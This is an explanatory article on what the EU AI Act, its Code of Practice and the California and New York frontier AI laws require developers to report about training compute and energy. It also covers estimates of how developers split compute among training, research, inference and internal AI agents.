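# What frontier AI transparency laws and codes require developers to report about compute use

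## How AI developers use compute, and which rules ask about it

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish information about those models and their risks, or to send it to a government. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act (2024), California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025). The related General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU Act. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also set federal reporting rules in the United States until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

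These laws and codes all rely at some point on compute, the processing work that AI chips do. Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is measurable. No agreed test measures how dangerous a model will be before it exists, but its developer knows in advance roughly how many chips the training will use and for how long, and models that took more compute to train have generally been more capable. The numbers in the laws mostly concern the training of single models, while developers use most of their compute for research, for serving customers and, increasingly, for AI agents that do the company's own engineering. A law can therefore require careful counts of compute, and the public may still not know how much of it a developer uses to make models safer.

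### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures speed. The amounts used in AI are so large that people usually write them as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations, and 10^26 is ten times that.

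Cloud companies do not bill by the operation. They rent out chips by the hour, and a chip-hour is one chip rented or running for one hour. Four quantities link the two units:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can do per second. For the Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a common yardstick, it is about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the fraction of that peak that the chip delivers over the whole run. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or other chips.

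A model that needs 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilization, because each chip does 0.4 × 10^15 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

Utilization is the uncertain number here. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on H800 chips, which have the H100's peak speed but worse memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, they assume 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 20% utilization, the run above would take 139 million chip-hours and cost twice as much, with the same 10^26 FLOP. An activity can therefore account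 for different shares of a developer's FLOP, chip-hours and dollars, and Denain and Wu give this warning about their own figures. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

### What the compute is for

The final training run produces the model that a company releases. People usually mean this run when they talk about a model's cost or a compute threshold. The experiments that precede it include small and medium runs that test an idea before the company commits to it, runs that generate synthetic training data, and whole models that nobody outside the company ever sees.

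Running a trained model also takes compute, called inference compute. Much of it serves customers, and some runs AI agents inside the company that write code, launch experiments and analyze results. Developers also use compute for safety research, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and developing methods to keep models under control. Safety research overlaps with these other uses, since safety researchers also train models, run experiments and use agents. People disagree about what counts as safety work.

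Developers seldom publish how they split compute among these purposes. The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024 and comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, chips and spending. Epoch started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts the full cost of 2024's research compute at $2 billion. Because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, Epoch combined the two as $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

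Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, so it based its estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, or about 86 million to 400 million chip-hours. For the other models, it estimated the FLOP and converted that to cost. Denain and Wu put the total for final runs at about $500 million, which is 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute and about 7% of its spending on all compute.

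These estimates are uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The $1.8 billion excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The two-year spread is a guess, and a three-year spread would raise R&D to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to 8%. None of these corrections would bring final runs close to a majority.

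Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute. Denain and Wu compared those figures with their own estimates for the final training runs, which came to 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes what MiniMax spent on them. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ in country, size and business, and at each of them final training runs used a minority of R&D compute.

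The newest figures are for Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in autumn 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's prospectus shows $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that free public access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. The same calculation for a year earlier gives about half, so the split can change considerably within a year. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first two quarters together.

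| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion, with internal use | $2.38 billion, without free access | Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | Epoch AI, from the prospectus |
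| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | Epoch AI, from the prospectus |

None of these breakdowns lists safety research separately. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The figures come from documents for investors, or from leaks of such documents. Investors want to know whether customers cover the cost of serving them, and the figures were not prepared to show regulators what a company does about risk.

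### AI labor

Anthropic's 66% includes the compute for its own use of its models. Part of that use is AI labor, meaning research and engineering work that AI agents do inside the developer. Until recently, AI labor was too small to matter much. OpenAI (2026) reports that before June 2026, agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. In October, Epoch AI found that the value of this usage had recently been doubling about every month.

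These numbers measure activity. An agent that runs for eight hours may accomplish either more or less than a person does in a day, and several agents may try the same task at once. The dollar amounts are list prices, which can be far above cost. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic itself uses a different measure, the share of code written by its model Claude. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the company told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, but this figure doesn't show what the code was for.

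Any account of how developers divide compute between safety and capabilities work should include AI labor, because AI agents use compute. Agents also do work that used to require staff, so a company could assign nearly all of them to capabilities work while keeping the same number of safety researchers, and its headcount would not show the shift.

### An invented developer

No company publishes a full breakdown of its compute use, so this example uses a hypothetical developer that uses 10^28 FLOP in a year and releases one model in that time. Its compute is divided as follows, with chip-hours calculated from the H100 speed and 40% utilization in the earlier example.

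| Purpose | Share of FLOP | FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run of the released model | 10% | 1 × 10^27 | 0.7 billion |
| Experiments | 40% | 4 × 10^27 | 2.8 billion |
| Serving customers | 35% | 3.5 × 10^27 | 2.4 billion |
| Internal AI agents | 10% | 1 × 10^27 | 0.7 billion |
| Safety research | 5% | 5 × 10^26 | 0.3 billion |
| Total | 100% | 1 × 10^28 | 6.9 billion |

The invented developer's total compute is realistic for 2026. It equals about 790,000 H100 chips running all year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by how many H100s it could replace. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented developer would spend about $14 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

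The proportions are also plausible, as far as they can be checked. The developer puts 65% of its compute into everything other than serving customers, close to Anthropic's 66%. Its final run takes about 15% of that 65%, which falls between Z.ai's share and MiniMax's. The real figures are in dollars, so these comparisons are rough. The 10% for agents and the 5% for safety research are assumptions, with no published figures to compare them with.

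Each activity's share of compute also depends on the unit. If the same developer's final run reaches 40% utilization and everything else reaches 20%, the final run still accounts for 10% of the FLOP but only about 5% of the chip-hours. If, in addition, safety research reaches only 10% utilization because it involves many small jobs and idle chips, the developer could truthfully report its share as either 5% of FLOP or 10% of chip-hours.

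### Threshold, reported figure, division

Lawmakers can use compute in three ways, most commonly as a threshold for deciding which developers have duties. The two state laws that Gluck covers in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* both set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 carries systemic risk. The invented developer's released model, at 10^27, exceeds both thresholds. California and New York then make no further use of the model's compute. They require the developer to publish a report covering such things as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessment results, but not a compute figure. From the threshold alone, the public can infer only that the model took more than 10^26 operations, not how much compute the developer used for safety research.

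A government can also require the compute figure itself. The EU Act makes providers record the compute they used to train each general-purpose model, and the 2023 executive order made companies report on large training runs and on the clusters they owned. Our developer would record 10^27 operations, or somewhat more if the rule also counts some of the experiments behind the model. A regulator can learn a good deal about the model from this number and check whether the developer falls under the rules. But the number covers only about a tenth of the developer's compute, and it would be the same whether the rest included 5% for safety research or nothing.

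To learn how a developer allocates compute internally, a regulator has to require it to report its total use over some period and how much went to each purpose. Such a rule takes more drafting than a threshold because it has to specify the period, the unit (for the reason just shown), and which work counts as safety. The developer also needs records that sort jobs by purpose as well as by user or cluster. Cost is a weak objection to keeping these records, because accountants already separate serving customers from R&D to report profits, though they have had no reason so far to separate safety from other R&D.

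None of the regimes in the table below requires such a division. The EU Code of Practice comes closest, since its signatories commit to giving the people responsible for managing risk adequate resources, including compute, but it sets no amount or share.

US rules could still change. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Forum expects this to affect laws like California's and New York's most. When it wrote in June 2026, a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, was awaiting the governor's signature, and the White House had just issued an order setting up a voluntary framework for some developers to share models with the government before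 release. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

| Regime | What it does with compute | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Threshold (10^25 FLOP) and reported figure | In force since August 1, 2024. Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2, 2025, and the Commission can enforce them since August 2, 2026. |
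| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Reported figure, plus a duty of adequate resources | Final text of July 10, 2025. Voluntary, for providers that sign it. |
| California SB 53 | Threshold (10^26 operations) | Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. In force since January 1, 2026. |
| New York RAISE Act | Threshold (10^26 operations) | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. Takes effect on January 1, 2027. |
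| US Executive Order 14110 | Threshold (10^26 operations) and reported figures | President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. |

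## Training compute and energy figures in EU model documentation

Unlike California and New York, the EU makes developers record how much compute they used to train each model. Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for each model and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. A provider is a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market.

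Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation. Point 2(d) covers the compute used for training, for instance as a number of FLOP, along with the training time and other relevant details of the training. Point 2(e) covers the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and a provider that does not know this figure may estimate it from the compute. According to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, these duties applied immediately to models launched on or after August 2, 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2, 2027.

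The Act does not specify how precise the figures must be or how to measure them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, drafted by a working group under Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, gives companies that sign the Code a more detailed list of what to document. Signatories must have the documentation ready when they put a model on the market, update it when relevant facts change, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. They can fill in a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, or record the same information in another format. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model documents only the modification.

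Beside each entry, the form has checkboxes for the groups that may receive it: the AI Office, the national competent authorities (regulators appointed by member states) and downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own products). Downstream providers get their entries without asking. The AI Office must request its entries, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only the entries strictly necessary for the task. Officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive.

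Downstream providers receive none of the compute and energy entries. The documentation form has no checkbox for the public, although the chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation.

### Chip-days and FLOP

On the form, signatories report training time in more detail to the AI Office than to national authorities. For the AI Office, they state what period they are measuring and give the training time in wall-clock days (ordinary calendar time) and in hardware days, each to at least one significant figure. A hardware day is one chip running for 24 hours, and signatories list each type of chip separately. For national authorities, they only pick a range: less than one month, one to three months, three to six months, or more than six months.

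The entry for training compute also has two versions. The AI Office can see the FLOP to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25, while national authorities can see only the order of magnitude, such as 10^24. A national authority that reads "10^25" cannot tell a model just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold from one several times larger. This has limited practical effect because the AI Office supervises those models.

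Both groups can also request a statement of how the signatory measured or estimated the compute. The Commission has issued guidelines on which operations to include in the total.

### Energy, and the compute for one task

Signatories report training energy in megawatt-hours (MWh), to two significant figures. For this figure, national authorities can see the same number as the AI Office. A signatory may enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate the energy because a compute or hardware supplier has not given it critical information, but it must then say what type of information it lacks.

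To estimate the energy, a developer can multiply chip-hours by the power each chip needs. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts on its own. Its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly doubles that, so 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable overall figure. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the previous section took about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilization:

69.4 million chip-hours × 1.4 kW = 97 million kWh = 97 GWh

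The signatory would enter this estimate as 9.7 × 10^4 MWh. At 20% utilization, the chip-hours double and the estimate rises to about 194 GWh, though the real increase would be smaller because chips draw less power when idle. Newer chips do more operations per unit of energy, so the same amount of compute can take much less electricity.

The form treats inference, or running the model, differently from training. A footnote explains that the "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI includes the energy for running the model as well as for training it. Because the energy for running a model depends on more than the model itself, the form asks for a compute benchmark instead. The signatory picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), names the hardware, and reports the FLOP that the task takes. Nobody can calculate the total compute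 used for inference from this figure without also knowing how much the model is used.

### The form for the invented developer

The invented developer from the previous section trained its released model with 10^27 FLOP. Suppose that it used 250,000 H100 chips for 116 days, and that the finished model needs 10^12 FLOP to generate one token. It would fill in the form like this:

| Entry | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request |
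|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock training time | 1.2 × 10^2 days | 3 to 6 months |
| Hardware days | 2.9 × 10^7 H100 days | no entry |
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Training energy | 9.7 × 10^5 MWh | 9.7 × 10^5 MWh |
| Inference benchmark (100,000 tokens) | 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Methods for compute, energy and inference | short descriptions | short descriptions |

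The AI Office could check these figures against one another. Dividing hardware days by wall-clock days gives the average cluster size, here about 240,000 chips. Dividing the FLOP used by the FLOP possible at peak speed gives a utilization of 40%. Dividing energy by chip-hours gives an average power of 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

Such checks would catch a misplaced zero but miss smaller errors. If the developer reported half the true FLOP, the utilization would come out at 20%, which is also believable. Rounding also makes the checks less precise. A developer that used the minimum precision would enter 1 × 10^2 days and 3 × 10^7 hardware days, and the cluster would seem to have 300,000 chips.

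These numbers describe one model, whose final run used a tenth of the developer's compute for the year. The form leaves out the experiments, except for any part that the guidelines count as training the released model. Signatories must document a model once they put it on the market, so a research model kept inside the company does not need a form.

The form gives the compute for an inference benchmark of 100,000 tokens, but not how many tokens internal agents or customers used, or how much compute went to safety research.

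Some safety work happens inside the final run, for example when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers can describe this work in the form's entry on the design of the training process, which has a recommended length of 400 words. The sample answer mentions training on human preferences "to align the model with human values". The AI Office could learn from that entry that the training had such a stage, but it would not learn how much compute the stage used, because the FLOP figure does not separate the stages.

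A developer that releases several models fills in several forms, but adding up the figures would not show much of its total R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released in 2024 accounted for less than a tenth of its spending on R&D compute.

### The missing measurement rules

Signatories have to describe their methods because no common method exists. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set one through a delegated act, a binding rule that adds detail to an EU law, so that documentation is comparable and verifiable. In November 2024, Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the Commission, said that the Commission could adopt such an act "once we have the methodology" (Euronews, 2024). His colleague Laura Jugel said that the Commission had asked standards groups to look for a comparable method.

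The Commission held a consultation for AI developers that ran until May 15, 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes it as part of a Commission-ordered study on how to measure energy use in training and inference. The study is also meant to support a possible energy label for AI, but the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for one, as MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act by December 2026.

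Until there is a standard method for measuring training energy, two developers can honestly report different figures for identical runs. For example, a hypothetical developer whose chips each draw 0.7 kilowatts would report 486 GWh if it counted only the chips' electricity, but 972 GWh if it included servers, networking and cooling. The documentation form does not specify which figure to report. The AI Office can adjust for the difference if the developer explains its method clearly, but the recommended length for that explanation is 100 words.

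### Signatories and first requests

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency rules. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). No large Chinese developer is on the list, including MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers whose spending figures appear in the previous section.

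Meta did not sign the Code, but it still has to document training compute and energy under Annex XI for any general-purpose model it puts on the EU market. It does not have to use the form's units or levels of precision, which makes its documentation harder to compare with that of signatories.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than a month after it gained its enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups, one about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither group concerned compute or energy. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has yet asked to see the compute and energy entries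 in developers' documentation forms, though the forms may well be complete and accurate.

### What developers publish anyway

Developers vary widely in how much of this information they publish voluntarily. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training compute and the hardware, citing competition and safety. In 2024, Meta published both the training compute (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) and the chip time (30.84 million H100-hours) for Llama 3.1 405B. These figures imply that the chips ran at about 34% of peak speed. The run would have used about 22 GWh counting the chips alone, or about 43 GWh at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Meta thus gave the public most of what the form would give only to the AI Office, although it later refused to sign the Code.

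The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800 chips, and warned that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Few developers have been as explicit about what a training figure excludes. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million, which DeepSeek calculated from those chip-hours, leaves out the same work.

Companies have also published energy figures for inference. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. It gave no figure for training and no total number of prompts, so the public could not calculate Gemini's total energy use. For most of the largest models, outsiders depend on estimates. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 was more than four times the lower end.

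### The dispute over energy disclosure

The "N/A" option is the most openly disputed part of the form. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the exemption violates the Act and makes the disclosure duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

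The text of the Act supports Lagodinsky's position. Annex XI covers estimated as well as known energy consumption, and *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, repeats that a provider can base an unknown figure on its computational resources. A developer that rents chips by the hour knows which chips it rented and for how long, but it may not know how much electricity the cooling used or how much power the chips drew. An estimate of those would be off by perhaps a factor of two, while the form lets signatories round the FLOP figure they give national authorities to the nearest power of ten.

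The "N/A" option is arguably reasonable, since a developer cannot measure what its cloud supplier will not disclose, and an entry explaining what is missing is more honest than a guess. But the form's instructions on method allow estimates from compute, so a strict reading would leave few cases for "N/A". Because the forms are confidential, outsiders cannot count how many signatories have used it.

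The Commission first told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to answer the specific concerns about energy reporting and to justify its claim that it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She closed the inquiry on October 8 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026), but an ombudsman cannot order the Commission to change the Code.

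Even if Lagodinsky got everything he asked for, only regulators would receive the energy figures. According to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), the European Parliament wanted stronger climate provisions in June 2023, and later negotiations weakened them, especially on the energy used for inference.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep the energy figure private, because it reveals roughly how much compute they used. Anyone who knew the invented developer's figure of 9.7 × 10^5 MWh, and that it trained on H100s, could calculate that it used about 0.7 billion chip-hours. At 15% to 40% utilization, that is between 3.7 × 10^26 and 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. Competitors would learn more from a range this narrow than Epoch AI could establish about GPT-4.5. Disclosure would also let researchers compare models without relying on leaks, and the companies' interest in secrecy has to be weighed against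 that.

In a parallel dispute over data centers, the Dutch investigative nonprofit Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint against the Commission in autumn 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by Antena 3 in *Comisia Europeană este acuzată că ascunde consumul uriaș de energie și apă*. It accuses the Commission of hiding the energy and water use of individual data centers, in breach of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. A 2024 EU law forbids the Commission and national governments to release figures for single facilities, so the public sees only totals. European data centers used 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and the complainants say even this total rests on incomplete data. The invented developer's compute for the whole year would need about 9.7 terawatt-hours, nearly half as much, but its form would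 show only a tenth of that.

On September 21, 2026, the Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, and it expects the first labels from August 15, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026). The scheme rates buildings, and one building may house training runs, experiments and customer traffic for several companies. Publishing each building's electricity use would help outsiders estimate a developer's total compute, at least where the developer is the only occupant, but they would still need the developer's records to find out what the compute was for.

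## What counts toward cumulative training compute

The FLOP figure in a developer's EU documentation depends on which operations the developer counts. A new model usually goes through several kinds of training, often on data that other models generated, and each step takes compute. Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify which operations to count. California and New York use a much shorter rule.

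### Two thresholds and two ways of counting

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

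The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard for companies to check, so the Commission added a rule of thumb with a lower compute threshold in its guidelines. It considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large dataset. But a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be if it is unusually versatile.

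The Commission's April 2025 draft set this threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it because some of the models it had used as examples came from academic groups and nonprofits that trained them only for research. When the final text came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

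The Commission uses a different count for each threshold. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. It uses the broader cumulative count to decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and for every model with systemic risk. If a developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data for it, the narrow count would be 8 × 10^24 and the cumulative count would be 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

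The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission does not appear to have revised them by December 2026, because its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the text of July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026 in one place and April 28, 2026 in another, but it describes the 2025 rules, so these dates are probably errors. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

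### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or it becomes clear that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before they start the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking compute for as long as it develops the model, including after release, because later training adds to the total.

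The notification gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. At the same time, they can argue that their model does not carry systemic risk despite its compute, for example by showing that it performs worse than the most advanced models. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model still poses a risk even if safeguards reduce it. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

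It is less clear when a provider "knows" that its model will exceed the threshold. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss notification at the point where a developer commits resources to pre-training. They also see a need to clarify how certain a provider must be.

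### Companies that modify a model

The European Commission treats a company that further trains an existing model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) to stay below this level, according to its *General FAQ*. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified model does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission.

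Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. This limit can be calculated only because Meta published the training figure. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. For the largest models, a company that doesn't know the original figure therefore reaches the limit sooner than one that does. This could matter because companies that build on a model do not receive the compute entries in its documentation.

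The Commission dropped a similar rule for a developer's changes to its own models. Under the draft, a change that used more than a third of the original compute would have produced a distinct model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. In the final version, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model, even if the provider sells versions under different names. The European Commission says in the FAQ of its AI Act Service Desk that it could not yet find a good boundary between versions and chose this rule for legal certainty.

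The rule adds up compute across releases, which is strict, but it can also give developers more time to comply. The Commission accepts that a release today may qualify for the grace period, which lasts until August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025, if that release descends from an older pre-training run.

### What the Commission includes and leaves out

Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to count. The European Commission concluded that it could not write an exhaustive list, because the methods change too quickly. Its annex instead asks providers to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and then gives examples on both sides:

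| Compute used for | Counts toward the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training existing weights (learned parameter values) that the developer merges into the model or starts it from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
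| Evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and other purely diagnostic work | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

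Providers may leave out the items marked "No", and the Commission may change the list as the technology develops.

**Synthetic data.** Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training the same model on it, but developers often generate far more tokens than they use. In the annex's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, so generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as training on it. Public data is excepted because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore exclude the compute used to generate a dataset from its total by publishing the dataset, though few would give competitors a valuable dataset just to do that.

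**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the parent. The compute used to run the parent to produce the student's private training data counts, but the compute used to train the parent does not. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 10^27 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data with the parent and 5 × 10^24 to train a new student. The student's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, although the parent's training compute was 100 times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the student because of its capabilities. If the developer had instead started the student from a trimmed copy of the parent's weights, the parent's 10^27 FLOP would count as well.

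The developer might also have to treat a model distilled from its own model as a version of the original. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another, but it does not settle whether the two count as one model.

In reinforcement learning, the compute used to update the model's parameters counts. The compute for the model's attempts at each task should count too, since the attempts are private data that the model generates for its own training. They can take more compute than the updates. The compute for training a reward model, which scores the attempts, does not count. The annex does not mention the compute for running the reward model, but it probably counts under the general rule because the scores shape what the model learns.

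If a training run fails and the developer resumes from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy counts because it is part of the finished model. If the developer starts over, only the lessons from the failed run carry over, and the Commission does not count the compute spent learning them. This exclusion covers most of a developer's research, but the Commission limited it to lessons that humans learn. Read literally, it would not cover the many experiments that AI agents now run and whose results they apply themselves, so the general rule might bring that compute into the total. The Commission probably did not intend this, since agents did much less of this work in July 2025.

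Evaluations for dangerous capabilities do not count toward cumulative training compute because they measure the model without improving it. But if a developer trains on the model's bad answers from red-teaming, the compute used to generate those answers should count as synthetic data generation.

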